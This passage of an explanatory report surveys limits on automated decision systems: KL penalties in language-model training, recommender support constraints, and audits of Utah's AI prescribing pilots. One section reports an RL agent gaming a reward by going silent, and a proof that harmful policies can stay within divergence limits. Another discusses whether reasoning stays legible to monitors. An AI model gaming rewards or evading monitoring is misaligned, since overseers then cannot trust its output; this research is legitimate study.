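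Because R-LLMC generates the rationale after choosing the treatment, the text cannot affect the dose. If one model produced both together, training it to write different explanations could also change its treatments. The drawback is that the rationale model must justify whatever treatment it receives, even a mistaken one.

In 1,000 test decisions, the rationales cited shock more often when lactate was high, and kidney trouble more often when creatinine was high. This shows that the rationales match the patient's chart, but it doesn't show that they match the decision. The training examples came from a model that had seen how each patient's stay ended. The researchers removed the outcomes and rebuilt the examples from earlier readings, but they acknowledge that some hindsight may remain.

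A more demanding test would have the rationale model write a rationale for a treatment that the selector had rejected. If doctors found it as convincing as the rationales for selected treatments, they would know to ignore the rationale when judging a recommendation. The paper's example of a reviewer lowering a fluid dose only illustrates the interface, and no clinicians tested it.

### A penalty in place of a list

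Most language models have no list of 25 answers. Developers who train them by reinforcement learning have often used a softer limit, which Lambert describes in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models. The model maximises

reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

The reference is usually the same model before this stage of training. Each token is an action, and the text so far is the state. β sets the strength of the penalty.

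As in the closeness method from robot control, the best policy multiplies each of the reference's probabilities by a factor, here e^(reward/β), and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference gives one reply a probability of 1 in 10,000, and that reply earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. Its probability rises to about 0.03% with β = 1 but to 69% with β = 0.1, so an auditor still has no firm limit to test.

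### Staying close to an imitator

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that even a fixed limit on divergence can fail to keep a model's behaviour human, because the reference only imitates people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because it has too little data to rule it out. An agent that also takes the action 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from people.

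The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that weighs every program that might describe human behaviour and favours shorter ones. Each program has a twin that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then switches to whatever earns the most reward. Past data cannot distinguish the two. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the twin is only slightly longer, so the imitator must give it significant weight. An agent can wait for the event and then follow the twin while diverging only slightly from the imitator.

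Cohen and colleagues proved that the share of the limit this uses depends on how simple the event and the reward are to describe, not on how long the agent acts afterwards. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never occurred, and their number falls extremely slowly. The proof concerns an imitator that no computer could run. It shows that a harmful policy can fit within the limit, but not that training would find it.

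The experiment tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and the agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The experiment limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation, instead of penalizing it.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program rated an empty reply as neutral, which scored half the maximum. The first few silences used most of the 20 nats. After that, the transcript made further silence likely, so continuing used almost no more. With 10 nats, the agent did this less consistently.

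The reference would produce a behaviour that diverges from it by 10 nats roughly once in 22,000 tries. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations had a teacher who kept answering with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from people than from the model of people. Longer conversations with the same total limit on divergence did not make silence rarer, and with a limit of 20 nats they made it more common. An agent's behaviour can therefore change completely while its average divergence per token stays low.

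The silent teacher was also easy to predict, which shows that a limit on divergence can produce simple but undesirable behaviour. When another language model compared transcripts, it judged the original Mixtral more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat agent 96% of the time, and better 89% of the time.

R-LLMC has some protection against this because its language model receives the patient's current readings and accumulated doses, not a transcript of its own answers. An odd choice is therefore less likely to use fewer nats when repeated. The limit of 1.2 nats per decision still allows up to about 11.5 nats over the 9.6 decisions of an average test stay, slightly more than the smaller budget in the experiment. The other half of the argument still applies. For an unusual patient, a treatment may have a probability of 5% because of the model's uncertainty about what doctors would do, and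 selection can raise that to 34%.

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. It keeps several plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns. Suppose three models give action A probabilities of 70%, 75% and 100%, and action B probabilities of 30%, 25% and 0%. The imitator then takes A 70% of the time, never takes B, and asks a person for help the remaining 30% of the time. If one of the plausible models is correct, an agent that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the people being imitated. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, so the researchers could not test it.

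### Whether the penalty keeps text readable

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other programs can monitor that text for problems. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. The reasoning of Claude models was more legible. Developers sometimes keep a KL penalty to try to keep reasoning legible.

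Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) tested the KL penalty's effect on wording most directly, in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* They trained a small model to turn structured facts into sentences and rewarded it for using fewer tokens. Each sentence had a longer and a shorter correct form, for instance with or without the word "that", and people use both depending on context. Without the penalty, the model dropped "that" over 98% of the time, however weak the reward for brevity was. With the penalty, it shifted toward the shorter form more slowly. The habit spread to related phrases in both cases, but it spread to one of four unrelated constructions only without the penalty. The researchers measured how much the text differed from human writing but did not have people read it.

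The penalty mattered more in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026), which trained a model to describe things so that a listener could pick them out. Without the penalty, its descriptions shrank to one or two tokens on average and its overall performance fell.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that there is an unavoidable tradeoff between readability and reward. They prove that when only the final answer earns a reward, a model's language can drift from human language without limit, and that any cap on the drift also caps the reward. The second result is weaker than it sounds because they measure drift by KL(people ‖ model), which becomes infinite if the model stops giving wrong answers that people sometimes give. A model could therefore count as drifting because it was always right, even if its reasoning were perfectly clear.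 The usual penalty measures divergence in the other direction, which stays finite in that case.

Their experiment is more informative about reasoning, though it did not test a penalty. They trained three small models on school mathematics, by rewarding correct answers or by having the models copy worked solutions. They then had other models predict each answer from part of the reasoning, without the question. For two of the three models, reasoning learned from rewards was harder to follow, even between versions with similar accuracy. The third model could already solve many of the problems before training, and its reasoning stayed about as legible.

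Text can also be readable without reflecting how a model reached its answer. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that a KL penalty could make a model's written reasoning less faithful to what the model did. Removing the penalty would not guarantee faithful reasoning, since *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding correct answers is not enough to make the reasoning affect the answer. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju found that rewarding correct answers can make reasoning more informative early in training, but that this depends strongly on the training data.

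Many developers have stopped using the penalty, mainly to improve performance. According to Lambert, the 2026 training methods for the GLM-5 and Kimi models leave it out. While training TMax, an agent that works through a computer's command line, Lambert's own team found that a small penalty made training breakdowns less severe but lowered the reward, so they set it to zero.

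## Recommender systems: what is lost when untried items are excluded

R-LLMC chose from 25 treatments, but a recommender system, which picks videos, songs or products for each user, may choose from billions of items. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a short-video platform of that size. For each request, one set of programs picks hundreds of candidates, a ranking model scores them, and a final step assembles what the user sees. The platform's log records what it showed and how users responded. The system that produced the log is a behaviour policy, which recommender researchers call the logging policy.

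### Why the log covers so little of the catalogue

Suppose a platform has 10 million users and 1 million videos, and each user sees 1,000 different videos a year. The year's log covers 0.1% of the possible pairs of user and video. The gaps are not random, because the system shows people what it expects them to like. People can respond only to what they see, and the next version learns from those responses. Popular items keep collecting evidence, while a new item starts with none. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the video feed of Taobao, a Chinese shopping service, only 6.2% of what users saw came from categories they had not encountered recently.

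*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) explains that both common ways of learning from a log get worse as the catalogue grows. A model that predicts rewards has to extrapolate to more items, and importance sampling becomes more erratic as the probability of any one item approaches zero. Recommender researchers have an advantage over those who study sepsis in that they often treat each recommendation as a separate decision (a contextual bandit), so the importance weights do not multiply over a long history.

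### How an untried item can look perfect

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, studied what happens when the logging policy never takes some actions. Importance sampling averages only the weighted rewards of logged choices. An item the logging policy never shows adds nothing to this average, so the method treats its reward as zero. A learner will therefore avoid untried items if rewards run from 0 to 1, since zero is the worst possible result, but will prefer them to everything in the log if rewards run from −1 to 0, since zero is then the best.

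The support divergence measures how exposed a policy is to this error. It is the probability that the new policy gives to actions the logging policy never takes, averaged over situations:

D(π|π₀) = average over x of [Σ π(y|x) over all y with π₀(y|x) = 0]

Here π(y|x) and π₀(y|x) are the probabilities that the new policy and the logging policy show item y in situation x.

Suppose rewards run from −1 to 0, and a policy has a true value of −0.7 and a support divergence of 0.6. If every unsupported choice earns −1, those choices contribute −0.6 to that value. The log contains none of them, so the estimate includes only the remaining −0.1. A much better policy that chooses only supported items and has a true value of −0.1 gets the same estimate. Even infinite data from the same logging policy would not distinguish the two policies.

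### Forbid, fill in or cap

Sachdeva and colleagues compared three remedies. The first is action restriction, which sets the probability of every unsupported action to zero and rescales the rest:

π̄(y|x) = π(y|x) / (1 − u(x)) if y is supported, and 0 otherwise

Here u(x) is the total probability that the policy gave to unsupported actions in situation x. The rescaling is the same as in the policy that allowed only the most common arthritis treatments.

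The second remedy fills in the missing rewards. For each logged situation, it adds

Σ π(y|xᵢ) × r̂(xᵢ, y) over all unsupported y

to the weighted reward, where xᵢ is that situation and r̂ is an assumed reward. A cautious designer can assume the lowest possible reward, which would correct the estimate in the example from −0.1 to −0.7. The alternative is to use a model's prediction. A popular method called doubly robust estimation does this too, because it combines predictions with corrections from the log, and the log offers no corrections for unsupported actions.

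The third remedy caps the support divergence:

D(π|π₀) ≤ κ

With κ at 0.05, at most 5% of recommendations can go to untried items. Designers can estimate the share that goes to untried items, called the support divergence, without listing those items, because the support divergence and the average importance weight add up to 1 in expectation. Suppose the logging policy shows A and B half the time each and never shows C, while the new policy shows A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. The weights are 1.2 for A and 0.6 for B, which average 0.9, so the support divergence is 0.1, the new policy's probability of showing C.

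This estimate needs a lot of data when some logged actions are rare. If the smallest non-zero logging probability is 1%, the researchers' worst-case formula requires about 184 million records to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an estimate within one percentage point of the true value. In their experiments, the estimate approached the right value as the data grew. But in a large catalogue, the smallest probabilities would be far below 1%.

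### Why the ban did worse than the cap

Sachdeva and colleagues tested the remedies on two ordinary datasets that they turned into choice problems, not on a live recommender. In the first, the system received a small photograph and chose one of ten labels, with a reward of 1 for the correct label. The second used credit-card transactions, with 20 of the numbers describing each transaction serving as the situation and another 8 as the rewards for eight actions. To create gaps in the log, the researchers set every logging probability below 1% to zero.

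Action restriction did markedly worse than the cap on both datasets and gained the least from more data. The researchers suspect that it often removed the best action, which more data could not restore. The cap and doubly robust estimation did well on both datasets. With the cap, the policy labelled about 88% of photographs correctly when 43% of actions were unsupported, and about 85% when 81% were unsupported. (These figures only make sense as accuracies, though the paper's caption calls them error rates.) When the researchers weakened the reward model by giving it fewer inputs, the methods that relied on its predictions did much worse. The cap's results did not change because it does not use a reward model.

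The results on photographs probably overstate the harm done by a ban. Each photograph has only one correct label, so a restricted policy must fail if the logging policy never chose that label for similar photographs. A catalogue of a million videos may contain hundreds that would suit a user almost equally well, so excluding one of them would do little harm. However, a ban in a real catalogue would exclude every new item. The strength of the cap was also tuned on validation data, so the results do not show how a policy would perform under a limit that a company or regulator had fixed in advance.

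The ban also requires more computation than the cap, which needs only the probability recorded with each past choice. To know whether an item is supported for a particular user, the system has to calculate the probability that the logging policy would have shown it. If the log combines data from 12 monthly versions of the policy, an item is supported when any of them could have shown it, so the system may have to run all 12 for every request.

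### Guessing about new items from their features

Standard offline methods cannot learn to choose an item that arrived after the log ended. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of such items from their features. Suppose a streaming service has used thumbnails with large titles and others with titles at the bottom, but never a large title at the bottom. If each feature adds a fixed amount to a thumbnail's appeal, the service can estimate the new combination's appeal by adding those amounts. The method also allows for interactions within a chosen group of features, provided the log covers every combination of them.

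The full method, PONA, blends this estimate with doubly robust estimation. Designers can set a lower and an upper limit on the share of recommendations that go to new items. In simulations with 243 actions, PONA performed as well overall as the standard method, which never chose anything new. It did about as well in a test based on KuaiRec, a dataset in which nearly all of 1,411 users had watched nearly all of 3,327 videos. The researchers could therefore look up how users responded to almost any recommendation. Raising the minimum share of new items lowered overall performance, because the policy then relied more on assumptions about how features combine.

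### Trying a few untried items on real users

A recommender can also test an item by showing it to someone, which is far less risky than trying an unproven drug. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, proposed using the log for actions it covers well and running live trials only for the others. Their method keeps a range of plausible values for each poorly covered action and scores the action by the top of that range. This is the opposite of pessimism, because it assumes the best plausible value for an action with little evidence until trials narrow the range.

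In a simulation with 20 actions, of which 12 already had accurate estimates, one version of the method needed about 20% as many trials as a method that ignored the log. It also beat the capped policy of Sachdeva and colleagues, both in simulation and on three classification datasets. That comparison favours the new method because the capped policy had no live trials to learn from. The accurate estimates in the simulation were the true values with small errors added, so the 20% figure assumes a very informative log.

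Trying new items can still lower the quality of the service. In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) first built a learner that had to show, with high confidence, that it would achieve at least 95% of the existing system's performance. In simulations with 800 known films and 200 new ones, it met this requirement but hardly ever chose a new film, even when the existing system performed worse than random choice.

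The learner can then release several policies in turn, with the limit applying to their average performance. If the first policy scores 1.05 times the existing system, the second can score 0.85 and the average will still be 0.95. The table shows results from a simulation in which the system picks a label for a document from 10,000 labels, 2,000 of them new. A value of 1 equals the existing system's performance.

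| Method | Value, poor existing system | New items | Value, near-optimal existing system | New items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner with a bonus for variety | 0.84 | 17% | 0.56 | 13% |
| Existing system plus 5% random new items | 0.99 | 5% | 0.98 | 5% |
| Safe learner, one release | 1.09 | 9% | 1.04 | 1% |
| Safe learner, five releases | 1.03 | 11% | 0.97 | 2% |

The standard learner broke the 95% limit in all 30 runs. When the existing system was poor, the safe learner improved on it while trying more new items than the simple 5% rule. When the existing system was already near-optimal, the simple rule achieved a slightly higher value than five releases of the safe learner and tried twice as many new items. It never broke the limit, while the safe learner broke it in 2 of 30 runs. The simple rule is also much easier to explain and check.

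### What live platforms gained from new items

Su and colleagues ran the closest thing to a live test of exclusion. For four weeks, they randomly removed part of the video catalogue for each user in the test groups and left the rest of the system unchanged. Fewer people had satisfying visits on a given day, judging by a model that predicts survey answers. This loss grew over the four weeks and was roughly proportional to the reduction in the number of videos that could find an audience. However, the removed videos included some that were already popular, so the test measures the effect of a smaller catalogue, not specifically the effect of excluding untried items.

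In another experiment, the researchers reserved some places in the feed for new and little-watched videos. They divided the videos as well as the users, so that each group could see only its own share of the catalogue. If they had divided only the users, a video discovered by one group would soon have reached the other, and the comparison would have missed much of the benefit. A video lost its reserved places once it had collected a set number of positive responses, and the researchers counted only what it achieved afterwards.

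With reserved places, the number of videos that received more than 100 positive responses within a week rose by 119%. Over three months, the number that passed 10,000, 1 million or 10 million rose by 48% to 54%. A strict evidence threshold would have prevented many of these videos from being shown. The gap between the groups also widened over time, which the researchers attribute to creators in the test group making more videos that found an audience. Nobody could have measured that benefit from earlier logs, because those videos did not exist when the experiment began.

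Exploring untried items can reduce engagement very little in the short term. *Online Matching* (2023) describes a live test that explored roughly 10 million recently uploaded videos and reduced overall user engagement by 0.05%.

Better targeting can further reduce the harm of trying new items. In *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) added a filter to a Google short-video service. The filter withholds a new video from a user if the user's predicted satisfaction is more than two standard deviations below the video's estimated average. If the system started with no expectation either way and 6 of the first 10 viewers were satisfied, the cut-off is about 31%. If 600 of the first 1,000 were satisfied, it is about 57%. The filter is most permissive when there is little evidence, whereas a support threshold is strictest then. In the live test, the service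 showed new videos 20% less often, yet the number of videos it could recommend grew by 10% and users were more satisfied with the new videos they saw. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), by several of the same engineers, describes a related system that divides a limited number of trial showings among new items according to how likely each is to find an audience.

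Showing more unfamiliar items does not always help. Fan and colleagues found that Taobao's ranking model overpredicted clicks by 15% in categories new to a user and by 4% in familiar ones. The excess rose to 24% when the platform artificially boosted unfamiliar items. Action restriction is meant to prevent this same overestimation.

The team then compared two ways of adding unfamiliar items to the candidate pool. Adding randomly chosen items did not significantly change the number of new categories users discovered (+0.12%) or video views (−0.17%). The other method, URED, added items that the ranking model had scored highly for a user in the previous 30 days but had never shown to that user. It significantly increased both the number of new categories discovered (+3.47%) and the number of videos watched to the end (+2.62%), but did not significantly change total views. The most active users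 got most of the benefit, and the least active got almost none.

Fan and colleagues argue that a high score shows the model has enough information about an item, but a high score can also result from chance error, and they do not report how accurate the scores were for these items. The viewing figures are better evidence, since users who were shown URED's items watched them for a meaningful time about as often as the platform's average item. The items were untried only in a narrow sense, because other users may already have watched them. A threshold based on views from all users could have allowed many of them, while one applied to each user separately would have excluded them all.

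### What an auditor could check

Forbidding untried items would shorten each user's list of possible recommendations, but nobody could review the resulting lists. URED's pool alone holds an average of about 926 items for each user it covers, and the platform has tens of millions of daily users. An auditor who read one user's list would learn little about another's.

The list would also depend on systems that may no longer be running. A video could be allowed only because a version of the recommender retired months ago had a small chance of showing it to that user. To confirm this, an auditor would need the old model and the information it had about the user at the time. Even then, the check would show only that the old model could have shown the video. Any support threshold would allow a misleading video that millions of people have watched and exclude a careful new one.

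Large recommenders already restrict their choices in another way, because the ranking model can choose only from the candidates that earlier programs nominate. Chapagain (2026), in *CASP*, points out that replacing one of these programs changes both which items can appear and how much the log reveals about them. CASP compares a fixed set of complete systems by

estimated value − λ × support burden

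where the support burden is the average squared importance weight and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When the log covers everything a system might choose, the effective sample size is roughly the number of records divided by this burden, so a burden of 20 leaves the equivalent of about a twentieth of the log. CASP also reports the largest weight and the share of choices that the log does not cover. In simulations and a test built from film ratings, it chose systems that relied less on weak evidence, though not always those with the highest estimated value.

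Such a report would help an auditor decide whether to believe a claimed improvement, but it gives only averages for the whole system. A 5% cap on untried items is met if every user gets one in each 20 recommendations. It is also met if one user in 20 gets only untried items and the rest get none. The auditor would also need figures for separate groups of users. Limits on the share of new items, like those in PONA, are easier to verify, because anyone with the log and each item's arrival date can count the new items.

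People who run a recommender may get more from tools for exploring it than from a shorter list. Taobao's staff have a dashboard that shows what a user has seen, lets them change how long a category must go unseen before it counts as new, and simulates the effect on the candidate pool. Fan and colleagues say the dashboard helped product managers and engineers agree on the launch, but they did not measure whether staff understood the system better or found more faults.

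None of these studies limited a recommender's candidates so that people could review them. A service could try this with one list for all users, such as 5,000 videos that its staff had watched and approved. Reviewers could read the whole list, and its contents would not depend on what earlier systems had shown. Staff could add new videos as soon as they had checked them. However, the ranking model would still determine who saw which video, and reviewers could not learn why from the list.

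## Automated prescribing in Utah: a short list of drugs and a schedule of audits

Utah lets some AI systems issue prescriptions from lists of drugs that people approved in advance. In a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health can start patients on acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Prices start at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). An older pilot lets an AI called Doctronic renew about 190 common medicines for $4 each, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Both lists restrict what the AI can do, though neither comes from a support threshold. Doctors also have to check the AIs' decisions on a fixed schedule, so the pilots show how the length of a list affects the work of auditing.

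### What the acne system may prescribe

Nolla's AI works from photographs of the patient's face and a set of clinical facts. It can choose only among preapproved treatment plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, all applied to the skin, as examples of permitted drugs. The AI may not prescribe oral drugs, including hormonal treatments and isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects.

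The AI must also turn away some patients or pass them to a doctor. These patients include anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne, organ impairment or a known reason to avoid the drug.

Outside clinicians and a working group from the state's medical licensing board reviewed Nolla's proposal, including its list of drugs, and the state's Division of Professional Licensing had to agree before the pilot could start. Applicants usually revise their proposals several times, and the revisions can include changes to the list. The office defends the final list by describing the drugs as first-line and low-risk, and does not cite a trial for each one.

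### Trials, low risk and popularity

A first-line treatment is one that guidelines recommend trying first, usually because it did well in clinical trials. Trials can avoid confounding by assigning patients to treatments at random, whereas a count in a log shows only that doctors used the drug. For example, US dermatology guidelines advise against using clindamycin on its own because bacteria can become resistant to it. If many doctors used it alone anyway, a rule based on counts would classify that use as well-evidenced.

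Low risk is a separate reason for putting a drug on the list. Here it means that a mistake would do little harm, however likely the mistake is. A patient who gets the wrong acne cream will probably have irritated skin for a few weeks, so the state can accept more uncertainty about the AI's accuracy than it could for a blood thinner.

Doctronic's list relies more on popularity. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs, drawn from those most commonly prescribed in Utah. The company proposed the list and described the drugs as having established safety profiles and little potential for abuse. The list gives each drug's class and one or two conditions it treats, but no prescription counts or trial results.

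A drug can be common in Utah without being well-evidenced for a particular patient. Doctronic's other restriction helps more, because the AI may only renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written for the same patient. It can renew them for 30, 60 or 90 days and may not change the dose, so every renewal has at least one very close precedent. But that precedent may be out of date. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, their histories or circumstances have often changed. The arthritis policy that kept patients on their current drug had the same weakness.

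Common drugs are not always low-risk. The list originally included flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones, and a headache remedy containing the sedative butalbital, but the office later removed both. The list still includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, considers most of the drugs low-risk but warns that a programme like this can quickly grow beyond what officials first intended, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. A third company, Legion Health, has a narrower list of psychiatric drugs for patients already taking them.

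An auditor needs more than the names of the drugs. Doctronic's list includes ketorolac, a painkiller sold both as tablets and as eye drops, but doesn't specify which form. US labelling limits use of the tablets to five days, while the shortest renewal is 30 days. The agreement provides for limits on renewals of each drug, so the system may well refuse to renew the tablets, but the list does not show this.

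### What 500 reviewed prescriptions can prove

Under Nolla's announced schedule, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The state's version is stricter in places. In the first stage, two physicians must approve each prescription. To leave that stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a "hard stop", such as the rule against treating pregnant patients. Physicians then review decisions weekly and later check a monthly sample of at least 10%. An auditor would need to know which schedule applies, because a "weekly sample" could be any size.

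Suppose physicians review 500 prescriptions and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%

A good approximation is 3 divided by the number of cases. The table shows the result for each drug separately, assuming the 500 cases are spread evenly over the list.

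| Drugs on the list | Reviewed cases per drug | Highest plausible error rate for each drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 3 | about 167 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 50 | 5.8% |
| 20 | 25 | 11% |
| 200 | 2 or 3 | 63% to 78% |

With 200 drugs, the AI could be wrong most of the time about one of them and the review might not reveal it. To bring the limit on each drug's error rate below 1%, physicians would need to review 299 cases of each drug and find no errors. That is 2,990 cases for 10 drugs and 59,800 for 200.

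The table understates the uncertainty even for a short list. Each limit has a 5% chance of being too low, so with 10 drugs there is a fair chance that at least one is. For 95% confidence in all 10 limits at once, each would have to rise to about 10%. Prescriptions are also unlikely to be spread evenly. If 450 of the 500 patients received tretinoin, the other nine drugs would have five or six cases each, and their limits would be around 40%.

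The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If a physician catches only half of them, the overall limit doubles from 0.6% to 1.2%. If two physicians each independently catch half, it is 0.8%. Physicians who see the AI's choice before making their own may tend to accept it, so a second opinion is most useful when the second physician has not seen the first answer.

The 95% requirement is easier to meet than a requirement of no errors. An AI that agreed with physicians in 95 of 100 cases would pass, although its true rate of disagreement could plausibly be as high as 10%. Nolla reports that before the pilot, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations.

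Later samples can miss rare mistakes. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are wrong, a random 10% sample has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing all five. It would also contain only about two cases of a drug prescribed 20 times. Reviewers could learn more from the same amount of work by checking a minimum number of cases for each drug, including every case of the least prescribed drugs.

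### Doctronic's first nine months

Doctronic's original schedule treated the whole list as one group. Physicians had to approve renewals in advance for the first 250 patients, review them afterwards for the next 1,000, and then check 5% to 10% each month. With 192 drugs, the first stage would have provided about one case per drug. The office now requires 250 filled prescriptions for each group of medicines before that group can move to the second stage. If there were no errors in those 250 cases, the upper limit on the group's estimated error rate would be about 1.2%. But if the group contained 20 drugs, the upper limit for each drug would be about 21%.

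Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to state records that Nonalgorithmic describes. If only those completed renewals count, at most two groups can have reached 250. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that physicians were still reviewing every renewal in July. The system has therefore been far less automatic than the idea of an AI prescriber suggests. Some of the uncompleted requests may have been difficult cases that the system's rules passed to a doctor, a form of deferral, but some patients may have given up or failed the identity check.

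Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, reports that physicians agreed with the AI in 91% of cases at first and 97% after a second review. The state describes the second review as a check on cases where the AI and the first physician disagreed. Such a check can raise the agreement rate but can't lower it, because nobody rechecks the cases where the first physician agreed, and some of those physicians may have been wrong to agree.

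The 13 renewals that raised safety concerns, where both physicians disagreed with the AI, are more worrying. They make up roughly 2% of the cases reviewed if physicians reviewed about 600 renewals, or about 0.6% if they reviewed all 2,317 requests. The company reports no adverse events, but a few hundred renewals over nine months are too few to rule out rare harms, and some harms would take longer to appear.

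A disagreement rate is also hard to judge without knowing how often physicians disagree with each other. If two physicians reviewing the same cases disagreed on 9% of them, the AI's initial 91% agreement rate would look normal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies to publish this comparison every quarter, along with a general description of the disputed cases.

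Companies must send the state more detail than they publish. Doctronic's monthly reports must include how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. Separate figures for denials are useful because an AI that refused almost everyone could have a perfect safety record. Nolla must report agreement rates, hard stops, cases passed to doctors and complaints. It must also report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which physicians go back to approving every prescription. The standard figures do not include an error rate for each drug, so an auditor can't tell from them whether one drug has a high error rate despite a good average.

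There has been a dispute over who checks the figures. In April 2026, 11 of the medical licensing board's 14 members called for the Doctronic pilot to stop. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, saying that a physician was still approving every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). Mello had earlier criticised the lack of plans for an independent evaluation (Freeman Spogli Institute, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*). Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing Doctronic's results, and the state announced outside evaluators when it launched the new pilots in October (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

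### A permitted drug for the wrong patient

A short list prevents the AI from prescribing a dangerous drug that nobody approved, but a drug on the list can still be wrong for the patient. The AI could mistake rosacea for acne and prescribe tretinoin, which often irritates rosacea. An auditor who checked only that tretinoin was on the list would miss this mistake. Auditors also have to check the diagnosis, ideally by examining some patients in person, because a physician who sees only the photograph the AI used may make the same error.

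An auditor would need more cases to check whether the AI reads photographs equally well for five groups of patients with different skin tones. With 10 drugs and five groups there are 50 combinations, so 500 reviews provide only 10 cases of each. Even if none contained an error, the error rate for each combination could plausibly be as high as 26%. The auditor could study the diagnosis separately from the choice of drug, which would leave 100 cases per group and lower that limit to about 3%.

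Hard stops are easier to test because testers can use fictional patients, which puts no one at risk. They could submit 1,000 cases involving pregnancy and check that the system blocks them all. The state expects outside firms to test the safeguards this way. These tests cannot show whether real patients will answer correctly, since a patient may not know she is pregnant, for example.

Doctronic has to judge whether an old prescription is still suitable, though it doesn't make a new diagnosis. It checks a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses, and whether the patient has had the necessary laboratory tests. Some listed drugs, such as levothyroxine for thyroid disease, need regular blood tests. Jaiswal and colleagues, in a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article quoted by Nonalgorithmic, point out that public documents do not show whether the system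 has access to test results or doctors' notes. They warn that its rules cannot escalate a case based on data it does not have.

Missing information also limits the audit. If neither the AI nor the reviewing physician sees a worrying blood test result, they can agree and both be wrong. Doctronic must log every step of its decisions, but the agreement exempts its AI from the usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, so a patient who suspects a mistake may find it hard to check.

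### Whether a clinician can check the advice

US federal law has a different test for software that advises clinicians. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, some of this software does not count as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules for devices do not apply to it. To qualify, the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. It must also advise a health professional and must not analyse medical images. The FDA's guidance on the law, revised in January 2026, recommends that developers explain in plain language what data and reasoning the software uses.

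The Utah systems do not seem to fit this exemption once they run automatically, because a prescription can reach the pharmacy before any physician looks at it. Nolla's AI also analyses photographs to assess a skin condition. Falling outside the exemption would not settle which FDA requirements apply. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA permission before the pilot. Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought FDA permission, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

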